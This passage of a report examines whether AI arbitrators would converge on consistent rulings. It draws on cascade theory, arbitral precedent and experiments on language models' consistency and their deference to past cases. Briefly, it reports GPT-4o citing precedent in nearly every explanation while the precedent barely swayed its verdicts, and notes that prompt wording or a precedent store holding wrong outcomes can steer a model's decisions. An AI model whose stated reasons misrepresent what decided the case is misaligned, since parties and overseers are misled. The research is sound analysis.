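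People sometimes follow earlier decisions in this way even when doing so causes them serious harm. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research on patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. Courts may do it too. In *Stampede to Judgment*, Daughety and Reinganum (1999) model appeal courts that each have some private information and also see what other appeal courts have decided. In their model, later courts rely more and more on the earlier decisions. Their real example is a basic statutory provision that the US Supreme Court found unconstitutional after earlier decisions had upheld it.

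In theory, a modest amount of new evidence can end a cascade, because an arbitrator whose own evidence points against a 2–0 precedent still thinks the precedent is right, but with only 70% confidence. In practice, that new evidence may not arrive. Daughety and Reinganum argue that the Supreme Court rarely reviews questions on which the lower courts agree. A private forum may have no higher body to review its rulings.

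Written reasons could also prevent a cascade. In *Precedential Cascades* (1999), the law professor Eric Talley argues that cascades among judges require unusual conditions, partly because judges explain their decisions in detail. If later arbitrators could see every earlier arbitrator's private view, the evidence would keep growing and they would eventually settle on the right rule. Stone's precedent store is much closer to the conditions for a cascade, because it holds the verdict and only a hash of the reasons. Kotecha's published awards contain the reasoning, but reasons help only if they include the arbitrator's own view, and not just a statement that the Portland ruling applies.

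Machine arbitrators could easily supply this information. The forum would have the arbitrator decide each case without access to the precedent store, record the result, and then decide it again with access. If most of the first answers went against the precedent, the forum would have good reason to reconsider the rule.

### When arbitrators share a model

The 16% figure assumes that arbitrators make mistakes independently. But two arbitrators that run on the same AI model may misread a vague order in the same way, and the second ruling would then repeat the first without confirming it.

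Suppose that on half of all questions every copy of the model takes the same view, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the other half the copies err independently. The chance that a forum settles on the wrong rule rises from 16% to about 23%. The chance that a vote of 25 arbitrators is wrong rises more, from 2% to 16%, because extra copies can't correct an error they all share. Although each forum is more likely to be wrong, two forums that both use the model would agree more often, settling on different rules only 13% of the time instead of 26%.

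When a model's rulings vary from run to run, precedent removes the variation inside the forum but strengthens whatever tendency the model already had. Suppose an arbitrator orders a refund in 80 runs out of 100. If each case gets a fresh run and later runs follow precedent as described above, the forum will settle on refunds with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94%. This is an improvement if buyers deserve the refund, but if they don't, the share of wrong outcomes rises from 80% to 94%.

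Replacing the model might expose an old mistake, since a new model may have different weaknesses. But if the new model defers to stored rulings, it will keep applying the old rule. Only experiments can show how far language models defer to earlier rulings.

### What human arbitrators do

Arbitrators in some fields follow past rulings closely even though nothing obliges them to. *Arbitral Precedent* (Kaufmann-Kohler, 2007) compared four fields and found large differences in how closely arbitrators do this.

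The Court of Arbitration for Sport, founded in 1984, hears disputes over matters such as doping bans, and its panels usually follow its earlier awards. Athletes from different countries compete against each other, so a runner who gets a two-year ban has a strong complaint if a rival gets six months for the same offence. Ciarb's *The development of a uniform lex sportiva through the Court of Arbitration* argues that the same rules must apply everywhere because of sport's intrinsic value and the money involved. Most major sports bodies also send their disputes to the court, an advantage that competing marketplaces lack.

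Panels that decide who may keep an internet domain name also often follow earlier decisions. They all apply one short written policy to similar facts, although the complainant chooses the forum, which makes their consistency harder to explain.

Commercial arbitrators follow past awards much less. Most of their awards are confidential, and most of their disputes depend on the wording of one contract. Kaufmann-Kohler argues that the more developed a body of law is, the less it needs arbitrators to create rules. In England, a court may also undo rules that arbitrators created. Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitral Precedent in England and Wales* describes how a series of tribunals might interpret a contract term the same way, and the High Court might then reject that interpretation on appeal.

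Disputes between agents' principals resemble commercial cases in some ways and sports cases in others. The Portland case depends on the wording of one order, and ordinary contract law already deals with ambiguity. But agents place many orders on standard forms, so the same question will come up far more often than in ordinary commercial arbitration. Courts have also issued few decisions on what a hotel should infer from an order written by software.

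### Two tribunals and one promise

In investment arbitration, a foreign investor can bring a claim against a state under a treaty, and the parties usually appoint a new tribunal for each case. *The Role of Precedent in Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2019) reports that the field has no formal doctrine of precedent but that arbitrators regularly refer to earlier cases. *Application of Precedents in International Arbitration* (2021) still found inconsistent decisions in international arbitration more broadly.

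SGS, a Swiss inspection company, brought separate claims against Pakistan and the Philippines over its contracts with them to inspect goods before shipment. Switzerland had a treaty with each country in which the states promised to honour their commitments to investors. SGS argued that a government that broke its contract therefore also broke the treaty.

In *SGS v. Pakistan* (2003), the tribunal rejected this argument, partly because it would turn a vast number of ordinary contract disputes into treaty claims. In *SGS v. Philippines* (2004), another tribunal accepted it. That tribunal noted that the wording of the two treaties differed, but it also found the earlier tribunal's reasons unconvincing and held that no doctrine of precedent bound it. (SGS did not win straight away, because the tribunal paused the case so that the courts named in the contract could determine what the Philippines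 owed.)

A duty to cite or distinguish earlier rulings exposes conflicts between rulings but does not resolve them. The Philippines tribunal did everything Stone's draft would require. It found the earlier ruling, discussed it and identified a difference. The two tribunals still gave opposite answers to nearly the same question, and no appeal body existed to choose between them.

### What convergence requires

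Convergence within one forum requires fairly little. Arbitrators must be able to find and read earlier rulings on the same question, and they need some reason to follow a ruling they mildly dislike. The forum also needs a rule for which precedent prevails when two conflict. Under these conditions, a common question could settle within a handful of cases. Settling on a good rule is harder, because arbitrators must keep contributing independent views after the first few rulings, and someone must be able to reopen a question even when everyone agrees on the answer.

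For rulings to converge across forums, something has to connect the arbitrators. The Court of Arbitration for Sport hears most of the cases itself, and domain-name panels share a written policy. A common appeal body could also connect arbitrators. So could a public precedent store, although the SGS cases suggest that it would not be enough on its own. Forums that all used one company's model might agree without any of these arrangements, but they would also share the model's mistakes, and the company would have more influence over the rules than any single forum.

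Competing marketplaces have little commercial reason to set up a common appeal body or to open their stores to rivals. They could more easily agree on a standard order form. If every hotel booking form required the state, arbitrators would hardly ever face the Portland question, and disagreement between forums on the answer would matter much less.

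## How language models decide like cases and use past rulings

A standard form would keep the easiest disputes away from arbitrators, but harder ones would still reach them. Whether rulings on those disputes converge depends on how arbitrators decide open questions and how they use earlier rulings. Both are easier to study in a language model than in a judge, because a researcher can give a model the same case hundreds of times and change one fact at a time. The experiments so far have used court cases, insurance claims and refund requests, but not disputes between agents' principals.

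### Questions with a settled answer

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger is badly injured in a car accident and sues the driver, a friend. A court values the pain and other non-economic harm at $750,000. Under Nebraska law the passenger would receive all of it, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

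In half the versions, the court sits in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the other half, it sits in South Dakota, whose courts look for the state most closely connected to the dispute and use that state's law. The designers of the original experiment took this to be the state where both people lived. The versions also differ in where the accident happened and which of the two people seems more sympathetic, making eight in total.

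GPT-5 decided each version 25 times and reached the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, reached it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no measurable effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. Some of the judges may have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's test allows only one answer. A judge who thought the place of the accident and the hospital mattered more than the shared home state could reasonably have disagreed with the designers, so the gap between GPT-5 and the judges may be smaller than it looks.

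Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored 50% because it was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. It seems to have applied the law of the shared home state regardless of the court's own rule. An operator that ran each case 25 times and counted the outcomes would have found GPT-4.1 perfectly consistent.

GPT-5's score is also weak evidence about disputes like the Portland case. A model that can find the one answer its materials support will give that answer in every run, but it may still vary when the arguments are evenly balanced. An arbitrator could answer the accident question correctly 200 times and still order a refund in only half its runs of the Portland case. In Stone's design, software settles the disputes that have a definite answer and arbitrators get the rest, so balanced cases would make up much of their work.

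### Open questions

Appeals on which the judges disagreed are a reasonable source of open questions, because competent people read the same file and reached opposite conclusions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 such appeals, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They tested 20 set-ups, including large and small models with different amounts of reasoning before the answer.

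In one test the models saw the facts and the legal question but no arguments. They gave their usual answer in 71% to 97% of runs, and the large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did so in 89% to 97%. At 89%, two runs of the same case would disagree from 11% of the time, if the variation is concentrated in a few cases, to 20%, if it is spread across all of them.

Suttle and Lillis then added arguments for both sides and swapped their order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% for the large commercial models. They conclude that order matters well beyond the ordinary variation between runs. That looks right for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in one set-up changed its answer in 18% of trials, whereas two runs without arguments would have differed at most 6% of the time. It is less clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro and for GPT-5.1 on its lower reasoning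 setting, whose answers changed in 11% and 14% of trials, about as often as two of their runs would have differed anyway.

The quality of the arguments had a larger effect. Four models acted as advocates, and the researchers assigned them to sides at random, so each would have won half its cases if only the merits had counted. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which model judged. With the large commercial models as judges, the range was roughly 66% to 79%. Giving the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments in the case narrowed these gaps only a little.

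Some sensitivity to how a case is argued is healthy, since a judge ought to respond to a better argument. But it also causes inconsistency that no test on a fixed case file will reveal. Two small businesses with identical complaints about Portland could get different rulings because one used a better model to write its claim.

This line of research started with *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which summarised 500 split decisions of US federal appeal courts and asked three models to pick the winner of each, 20 times over. Even with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. One differing answer in 20 was enough for a question to count as unstable, so Gemini's figure doesn't mean that half of its repeated rulings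 conflicted.

The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found nothing unsound in either answer. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave the same considerations. A party that lost such a case would therefore have no mistake to cite on appeal.

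Suttle and Lillis took their American cases from this collection, and their study is the closest to a repeat on newer models. They measured the share of usual answers instead of the share of unstable questions, so we can't tell from the two sets of figures how much models have improved. They tested models from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

The operator's wording of the question can also affect the answer. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 older models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, in 138 scenarios that each depended on the ordinary meaning of a word such as "accessory." They worded each question in nine ways, for example ending it with "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?". Such small changes could produce very different conclusions, and the researchers warn that an interested party could exploit them. GPT-5's answers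 to the accident case did not change when Posner and Saran altered the prompt, but that question had a settled answer. The question of what "Portland" means in a two-line order is more like the insurance questions.

### Citing a precedent and following it

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), an earlier experiment, tested the effect of precedent directly. GPT-4o decided an appeal by a military commander convicted of helping forces that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether the commander's help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Some runs included a real precedent holding that it did not, which supported affirming the conviction, while others included a real precedent holding that it did, which supported reversing it. The researchers also varied whether the commander seemed sympathetic, and they ran each of the four versions 25 times.

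GPT-4o followed a persuasive, non-binding precedent much more reliably when it supported affirming the conviction than when it supported reversing it. The model affirmed in 49 of 50 runs with the first precedent and still affirmed in about 76% of runs with the second.

Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because most appeals in the training data fail. Newer models showed a similar pattern, almost always affirming when the precedent supported doing so and varying more when it didn't.

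A forum could easily miss a bias like this. Suppose an arbitrator tends to let sellers keep the money. If all the early precedents favour sellers, the arbitrator will appear to follow precedent. The bias will show only once there are precedents favouring buyers, which the arbitrator will fail to follow. A test of whether an arbitrator respects precedent therefore needs precedents favouring each side.

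GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its written explanations, including most of those in which it ruled against the precedent. When Posner and Saran told the model in another version to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, precedent no longer affected the outcome, but 89% of the explanations still mentioned it. An arbitrator that behaved like GPT-4o could comply with Stone's citation rule nearly every time while the precedents had little or no influence on who won.

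Precedent had a stronger effect on GPT-4o when the researchers asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar than when they asked it to decide the appeal as a judge. An operator could therefore change how much past rulings count by rewriting the prompt, without changing the stored precedents.

### The worry about formalism

On average, the 31 federal judges who had decided the war crimes case gave the precedent little weight and were more lenient to the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o and most of the other models that Posner and Saran tried behaved more like a group of law students who had taken part in the same experiment than like the judges.

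Lawyers use "formalist" for a decision-maker who applies the rules regardless of the result. Posner and Saran caution against concluding that formalist machines are better judges, because few people would say that the students are better judges. Experienced judges sometimes bend a rule that would produce an unjust result, and this may help to keep the law acceptable and up to date. Posner and Saran admit that they have no objective standard for deciding who judged better. They can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes that need only a mechanical application of rules, with human judges reviewing the results.

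The worry is more serious in a private forum than the modest stakes suggest. The Portland case involves little money, but deciding it takes judgment, and an arbitrator that follows every precedent would never correct a poor early rule about vague orders. But a hotel deciding whether to accept a vague booking couldn't rely on judges who follow the law about half the time. A small buyer who can't afford an appeal may well prefer a slightly harsh rule to an unpredictable one.

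### The facts and the outcome of a past case

A precedent can serve as a rule or as an example, a distinction that *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) takes from an old definition of the term. The precedents in the war crimes experiment came with a statement of the law, but many businesses keep only examples, which consist of past requests and the decision on each. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen et al., 2026) tested how such examples affect new decisions.

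They used refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and Best Buy. From 310 candidates they kept the 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, their main model, approved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. For each of these borderline requests they wrote near-copies whose facts clearly called for approval or for denial. The model then decided each original request with three near-copies shown beside it.

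In one request, an Airbnb guest asks for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes. The policy covers advertised amenities that do not work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six runs.

The researchers then showed DeepSeek three weak claims, such as one from guests who had left the hot tap running for an hour. DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six runs when all three claims were labeled DENY, and in all six when the same claims were labeled APPROVE. Yao and colleagues use the term *label effect* for this change in decisions when only the recorded outcomes differ.

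With the labels removed, DeepSeek approved the request in all six runs when it appeared beside the weak claims, and in none when it appeared beside three strong claims. One of the strong claims came from a guest who had no running water at all, and ten minutes of hot water looked like a minor inconvenience by comparison. This is the *facts contrast*, in which cases that deserved approval made approval of the new one less likely.

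Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5% without past cases. With them, its approval rate depended on both parts:

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Facts called for approval | Facts called for denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| DENY | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 39.1 points, averaged over the two columns. Yao and colleagues tried to remove the effect with instructions. A warning that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the outcome reduced it from 39.0 points to 21.8, while a direct order not to rely on past decisions reduced it only to 29.1. The effect also depended on how closely the past cases resembled the request being decided. When they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, it fell to about 6 points, too small to distinguish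 from chance.

Six other models decided the same requests. Each cell below gives two results in percentage points, the first from the original near-copies and the second from a stricter set that changed only the facts relevant to the disputed criterion.

| Model | Label effect | Facts contrast |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1, +51.9 | −23.8, −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
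| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4, −3.6 | −19.0, −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8, +2.3 | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

The largest Claude and GPT models showed no positive label effect on average, and Sol's decisions shifted slightly away from the labels in the stricter set. An average near zero can combine shifts in both directions. In the stricter set, APPROVE labels made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

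The facts contrast was negative in all six Claude and GPT models, with both sets of near-copies. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be learning from the strong claims what the new claim lacks, which is how a lawyer distinguishes a precedent. Or the strong claims may lead the model to apply a higher standard, even if the policy doesn't make the difference between them and the new claim relevant. Their data can't separate the two explanations. In the Portland case, an arbitrator might see an earlier refund for a booking that the hotel had cancelled outright. A good room in Maine might seem a lesser complaint by comparison, although the buyer couldn't use it either.

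Whether a model *should* follow the labels depends on the system. Yao and colleagues told the models to apply written criteria, so ignoring past outcomes was arguably correct. In a system of precedent, an arbitrator that ignored them would be failing at its job. The results show that showing a strong model old rulings isn't enough to make it follow them. They don't show that Opus or Sol would disobey an instruction to treat past decisions as binding, because nobody in this experiment gave the models that instruction.

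### A precedent store that contains errors

A model that follows the labels on past cases will also follow wrong labels, and in the DeepSeek experiment wrong labels swayed the model much more than correct ones. When the past outcomes were correct, DeepSeek's approval rate was 40.0% alongside approved claims and 32.1% alongside denied ones. These rates were close because the label and the facts of the past cases pushed the model in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. When the outcomes were wrong, the label and the facts pushed in the same direction, and the approval rate was 76.7% alongside wrongly approved claims and 6.4% alongside wrongly denied ones.

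Yao and colleagues also tested a more realistic setup, in which a keyword search picked three cases from a store of 780. Reversing every stored outcome moved DeepSeek's decisions by 24.9 points towards the false outcomes. When the store held no near-copies of the new request, the shift was still 15.6 points. They found no such shift in Opus or Sol.

In a live forum, each ruling would go back into the store. If an early panel wrongly refused a few refunds, an arbitrator that behaved like DeepSeek would refuse most of the similar claims that followed, and each refusal would become another precedent for refusing the next. Yao and colleagues tested only one round, so their results don't show how far this would go. The pattern resembles the cascades in economic theory, except that a model can copy an outcome without treating it as evidence of what an earlier arbitrator thought. Stone's store would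 be vulnerable to such a build-up of errors because it keeps overturned rulings without marking them as overturned.

Larger models do not fully solve the problem. Three people who had not helped write the cases judged a sample of the requests from the policy alone, and their consensus served as the human answer. Compared with using no past cases, retrieving past cases with correct outcomes lowered agreement with the human answer by 19.7 points for Opus and 15.4 points for Sol. Opus agreed more often when the stored outcomes were wrong than when they were right. Correcting every stored outcome would help DeepSeek but might not help Opus at all, because the facts of the old cases would still affect the new decision.

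The human answers cover only 39 requests, most of which the policy did not clearly settle, so lower agreement with them does not always mean a model was wrong. The researchers chose the requests because they were difficult for DeepSeek, and wrote the past cases themselves with help from an AI assistant. The past cases gave no reasons. If Opus had read why the company refunded the guest with no water, it might have been able to tell whether the reason applied to the new request.

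The store may also lack the ruling that an arbitrator needs. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested what models do when the authority a court relied on is missing from the list of candidates. It compared language models with decision models, which supply probabilities, and found neither reliable alone. Combining them cut the strongest language model's wrong citations by half. When Stone's exact search finds nothing relevant, an arbitrator that must cite something may therefore cite a ruling that doesn't fit.

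### Errors that models share

The best measurements of how often different models make the same mistakes come from a simpler task than judging disputes, in which models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared models' choices on this task with trusted labels.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they coincide. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each model is wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 implies that when one is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time.

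Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five weaker models had a correlation of only 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. If Stone's five-member appeal panel consisted of leading models with the same correlation of 0.56, it would be worth about 1.5 independent arbitrators. The formula measures how much separate evidence the votes contain. It does not predict how often a majority will be right.

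Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Among the six leading models in the study, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's own. Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, which is one argument for panels that combine them. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the three models individually.

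Different kinds of AI judge also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models at marking work against a set of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they spent more effort on reasoning. Some of these may not be true errors, because the human markers may have followed unwritten conventions. Every machine that read the criteria literally would then differ from the markers in the same way. Trades have unwritten conventions too, so machine arbitrators could agree on a reading that no hotelier would accept.

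Models' errors might overlap less on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a set of questions with fixed answers. Of these questions, 31.1% were answered correctly by all 15 models, 67.2% by only some, and about 2% by none. The study concludes that most failures are specific to particular models. But the 67.2% would include questions that only the weaker models missed, so it is little evidence of whether the strongest models miss the same questions. The models did share a tendency to choose a more concrete answer when the correct one was "none of the above" or similar.

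The 500 split appeals also suggest that models share tendencies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each agreed with the court a little over half the time. If their answers had been otherwise unrelated, they would have agreed with each other on about 50% of questions, but they agreed on 79%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that this may be due to similar training, or to summaries that made one side look stronger than it did to the court. The second explanation matters for any service that uses software to summarise cases for the arbitrator, because a slanted summary could mislead every model in the pool.

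### When the operator changes the model

A store of rulings may outlast several versions of the arbitrator that reads it. The most direct test of how this affects rulings would give successive versions of one model the same new disputes and the same precedents. Yao and colleagues ran a similar test, but on small and large models within a family instead of older and newer ones. Averaged over the two sets of near-copies, the label effect was about 34 points lower in Opus than in Haiku and about 35 points lower in Sol than in Luna. A forum that replaced Haiku with Opus would therefore get different rulings even if its store of precedents stayed the same. Yao and colleagues advise operators to repeat the tests whenever they change the model.

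*Silicon Formalism* compares successive OpenAI models, although without a store of past rulings. On the same car accident case, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, released in that order, followed the law in 90%, 50% and 100% of runs. If an operator had upgraded promptly, its rulings in Wyoming cases would have gone from mostly right to always wrong to always right, without any change in the law.

Smaller changes can matter too. In the war crimes case, GPT-4.1 moved towards the precedent at one temperature setting and away from it at another. The same set-up may also give different rulings when it is run again. Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same seeds, which are numbers meant to fix a model's random choices, and 24 of the outcomes changed. The overall effects of precedent and sympathy stayed about the same, but an individual party could still get a different ruling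 on a second run.

An arbitrator must also apply the rule that was in force when the parties made their deal. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested models on cases governed by older or newer versions of a statute. All nine set-ups in the main comparison scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families also did worse on the old law. Under Stone's protocol, an old mandate continues to govern deals already under way, so arbitrators would often need to apply superseded terms. A model that applies the newest rule by default would consistently decide those cases wrongly.

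A forum can't always avoid these problems by keeping the model it has tested. Suttle and Lillis had to switch from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through their research because Google had withdrawn the earlier version. They reran the original prompts on the new model before comparing results. A forum in the same position could rerun a sample of its old disputes, but the parties would already have received their rulings.

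## What online marketplaces and token juries show

A marketplace can keep its rulings fairly uniform without requiring anyone to follow earlier ones. eBay and Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, have settled millions of disputes mainly by writing and applying detailed rules. Meta's Oversight Board gives its past decisions some weight, and token juries such as Kleros and UMA pay strangers to vote on who is right. Nobody designed these systems for disputes over what an agent ordered, but all have decided real cases, many about as small as the Portland booking.

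### eBay's automated system

*Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) describes the system that eBay began building in 2003, when Rule became its first full-time employee working on disputes. About 1% of purchases led to a problem, and eBay handled more than 60 million disputes a year, worth about $100 on average. Rule ran the system, but the 60 million figure comes from a 2015 BBC report, and the average comes from eBay's internal data for 2010.

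On eBay, software first asks the buyer what went wrong and suggests likely solutions. The buyer and seller then negotiate through the site, and if either gives up, eBay or its payment provider, PayPal, decides. eBay pays for the process because few people would pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute.

Software also writes the buyer's opening message, using reasons that the buyer picks from a series of forms. Rule's team found that an angry first message usually ruined the negotiation. The seller, who has more reason to stay polite, may reply in free text. But a form can only record complaints that its designer foresaw. In most disputes about items, the complaint was that the item never arrived or was not as described. The Portland case fits neither, since the hotel supplied the room it advertised.

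If an eBay seller reports that a buyer hasn't paid, software handles the whole case and may give the buyer a strike. Too many strikes in a short time lead to suspension. Buyers can appeal, but they don't know that the software automatically grants every first appeal and that staff read only later ones. Because 98% of appeals concern a first strike, staff read only a few thousand appeals a year, out of millions of cases. eBay therefore treats all first appeals the same way, but nobody checks whether they deserve to succeed.

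eBay considered using precedent for one kind of dispute and decided against it. In 2005, car sellers complained that some buyers were threatening to leave bad reviews unless they got something extra. Rule's team modelled a review process on the panels that decide domain-name disputes, but it didn't want the work of searching old cases and arguing about them, so it wrote four guidelines instead. One let a reviewer discount a bad review if there was clear and convincing evidence that it contained a factual error. Three outside bodies took the cases in turn. Rule's team expected detailed guidelines to make decisions as consistent as precedent would, but Rule gives no figures to show that they did.

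Past disputes did affect later ones, because eBay used them to redesign the site. Many buyers and sellers were arguing over who should pay to return an item, so eBay made sellers' return terms more detailed and easier to see. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter. This is some evidence that clearer terms at the time of sale can do more to reduce disputes than good rulings can, although Rule doesn't report whether anything else changed in that quarter.

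Users rarely saw eBay as neutral, because it sets the fees, ranks the listings and suspends accounts. Rule had at first assumed they would, since eBay neither bought nor sold the items. eBay also had money at stake in some disputes. When a buyer didn't pay, the seller still owed eBay a fee on the sale, and sellers complained that hidden deadlines made it hard to get the fee back.

eBay also writes the terms for disputes with the company itself. Steiner (2026), in *eBay Can Force Disputes into Small Claims Court*, reported a new clause that lets either side take a small claim out of arbitration and send it to a small-claims court. The clause applies equally to eBay and its users, but only eBay could add it.

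According to Rule, the system more than paid for itself through lower customer-service costs and extra sales. Rule doesn't report an error rate or how often buyers and sellers won.

### Taobao's user juries

Taobao had a harder problem than eBay because Chinese courts gave small traders little help. Liu and Weingast (2018) argue in *Taobao, Federalism, and the Emergence of Law, Chinese Style* that the platform therefore had to do much of what a legal system does, including enforcing contracts, punishing fraud and settling disputes. Its payment service, Alipay, holds the buyer's money in escrow, so Taobao can enforce a decision without a court. In their account, the central government accepted this because it wanted the growth that reliable trade brings but didn't want independent courts that could limit its power.

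Some of Taobao's private rules later became public ones. Taobao let buyers return clothing within seven days without giving a reason, and in 2014 a state regulator adopted the same rule for online trading in general. The government also let a trade association representing Alibaba (Taobao's owner) and other companies write one of four drafts of a national e-commerce law. A rule that a platform writes for its own disputes may therefore come to bind its competitors too.

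In 2012 Taobao started letting users take a dispute to a jury of other users instead of a Taobao employee. Jurors are volunteers with good credit ratings who have used the site for at least a year. They see the evidence but not the parties' names, and they vote without consulting each other. The first side to reach a set number of votes wins. Taobao has set that number at 7 and at 16 at different times. It enforces the verdict by freezing the payment or taking money from the seller's deposit.

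Estimates of the number of cases vary widely. Liu and Weingast give 2,632,553 disputes by 29 March 2018. Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, give 16 million cases by the end of 2018. Their figure includes Taobao's own complaints about users' behaviour, and the two counts probably cover different kinds of case.

Taobao's jurors decide each case on the evidence the two sides submit, and earlier verdicts don't bind them. As at eBay, old cases matter mainly because the platform's operators learn from them. Liu reports in *You Be the Judge* that jurors' feedback led Taobao to change more than 140 policies in 2013.

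Kwan and colleagues tested whether jurors favour their own side, using 618,329 disputes between buyers and sellers on Taobao from June 2016 to February 2018. Taobao assigned cases to jurors more or less at random, so the researchers could compare how buyer and seller jurors voted on the same case. Seller jurors were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to vote for the seller. Because sellers won only about 40% of votes overall, that is a relative increase of roughly 10%.

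The gap was as large as 23 points among jurors with no experience, but 95% smaller among those with a typical amount. It was also wider in close cases. Kwan and colleagues estimate that this bias changed the outcome of at most 2% of cases, or about 12,000 in their data. Larger juries would help only a little, because the extra jurors would be less experienced. In simulations, sending close cases to experienced jurors cut the effect by at least 40%.

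Kwan and colleagues estimated only how much jurors favored their own side. Their estimate would miss a mistake that buyers and sellers both make, and they had no set of correct outcomes to compare the verdicts with. Losers appealed fewer than 100 of more than 600,000 cases, but that could be because they saw little chance of winning.

Jury voting was also concentrated, with the most active 1% of jurors, about 1,550 people, casting more than 70% of the votes. These jurors helped make the system fast. When 7 votes were enough to win, half of all cases were decided within 73 minutes. They may also have made the system more consistent, because the same people kept seeing similar disputes.

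Taobao has given users a limited role in writing its rules. Between June 2015 and February 2017, they voted on 42 rules, with more than 10,000 votes on each. In one vote, a majority backed higher compensation for buyers when sellers shipped late. But Taobao chose which rules to put to a vote, and it excluded those governing its own relations with users. An employee told Liu that Taobao introduced the votes to prevent revolts by sellers, about 300 of whom had protested outside Alibaba's headquarters in 2010.

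Juries also hear some disputes between Taobao and sellers who think it has penalised them unfairly. This means Taobao does not judge its own penalties, at least at first. However, it decides which kinds of case juries may hear, and a dissatisfied party can ask Taobao employees to re-examine a verdict.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram or leave them up. Outside experts sit on the board, and Meta pays for it through a trust. The board decides at most a few dozen cases a year, out of the hundreds of thousands that users send it. Meta must carry out the board's decision on each post unless that would break the law, but it may reject the board's policy recommendations.

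Under the charter, the board's earlier decisions have "precedential value," and members should treat them as highly persuasive in substantially similar cases. Meta has a weaker duty, which covers identical content in parallel contexts but not posts that are merely similar. When Meta finds such identical content, it only has to consider whether applying the decision is technically and operationally feasible.

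Meta has repeated a mistake that its Oversight Board had already identified. In January 2021, the board ruled that Meta should not have removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, which its software had treated as banned nudity. In 2023, the board took up a post that taught breast self-examination. Meta had removed that post too, and restored it only after the board raised the case. Two posts can't show how often Meta follows the board's rulings in similar cases, which an outsider could measure only with Meta's data.

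Meta also has a bank of banned images, a store of past decisions that its software follows exactly. In 2022 the board found that Meta had wrongly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to the bank, which caused the software to remove the cartoon wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the board took up the case. Meta treated the cartoon consistently until someone appealed, and the successful appeals did not stop the software from removing it when other people posted it later.

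### Token juries

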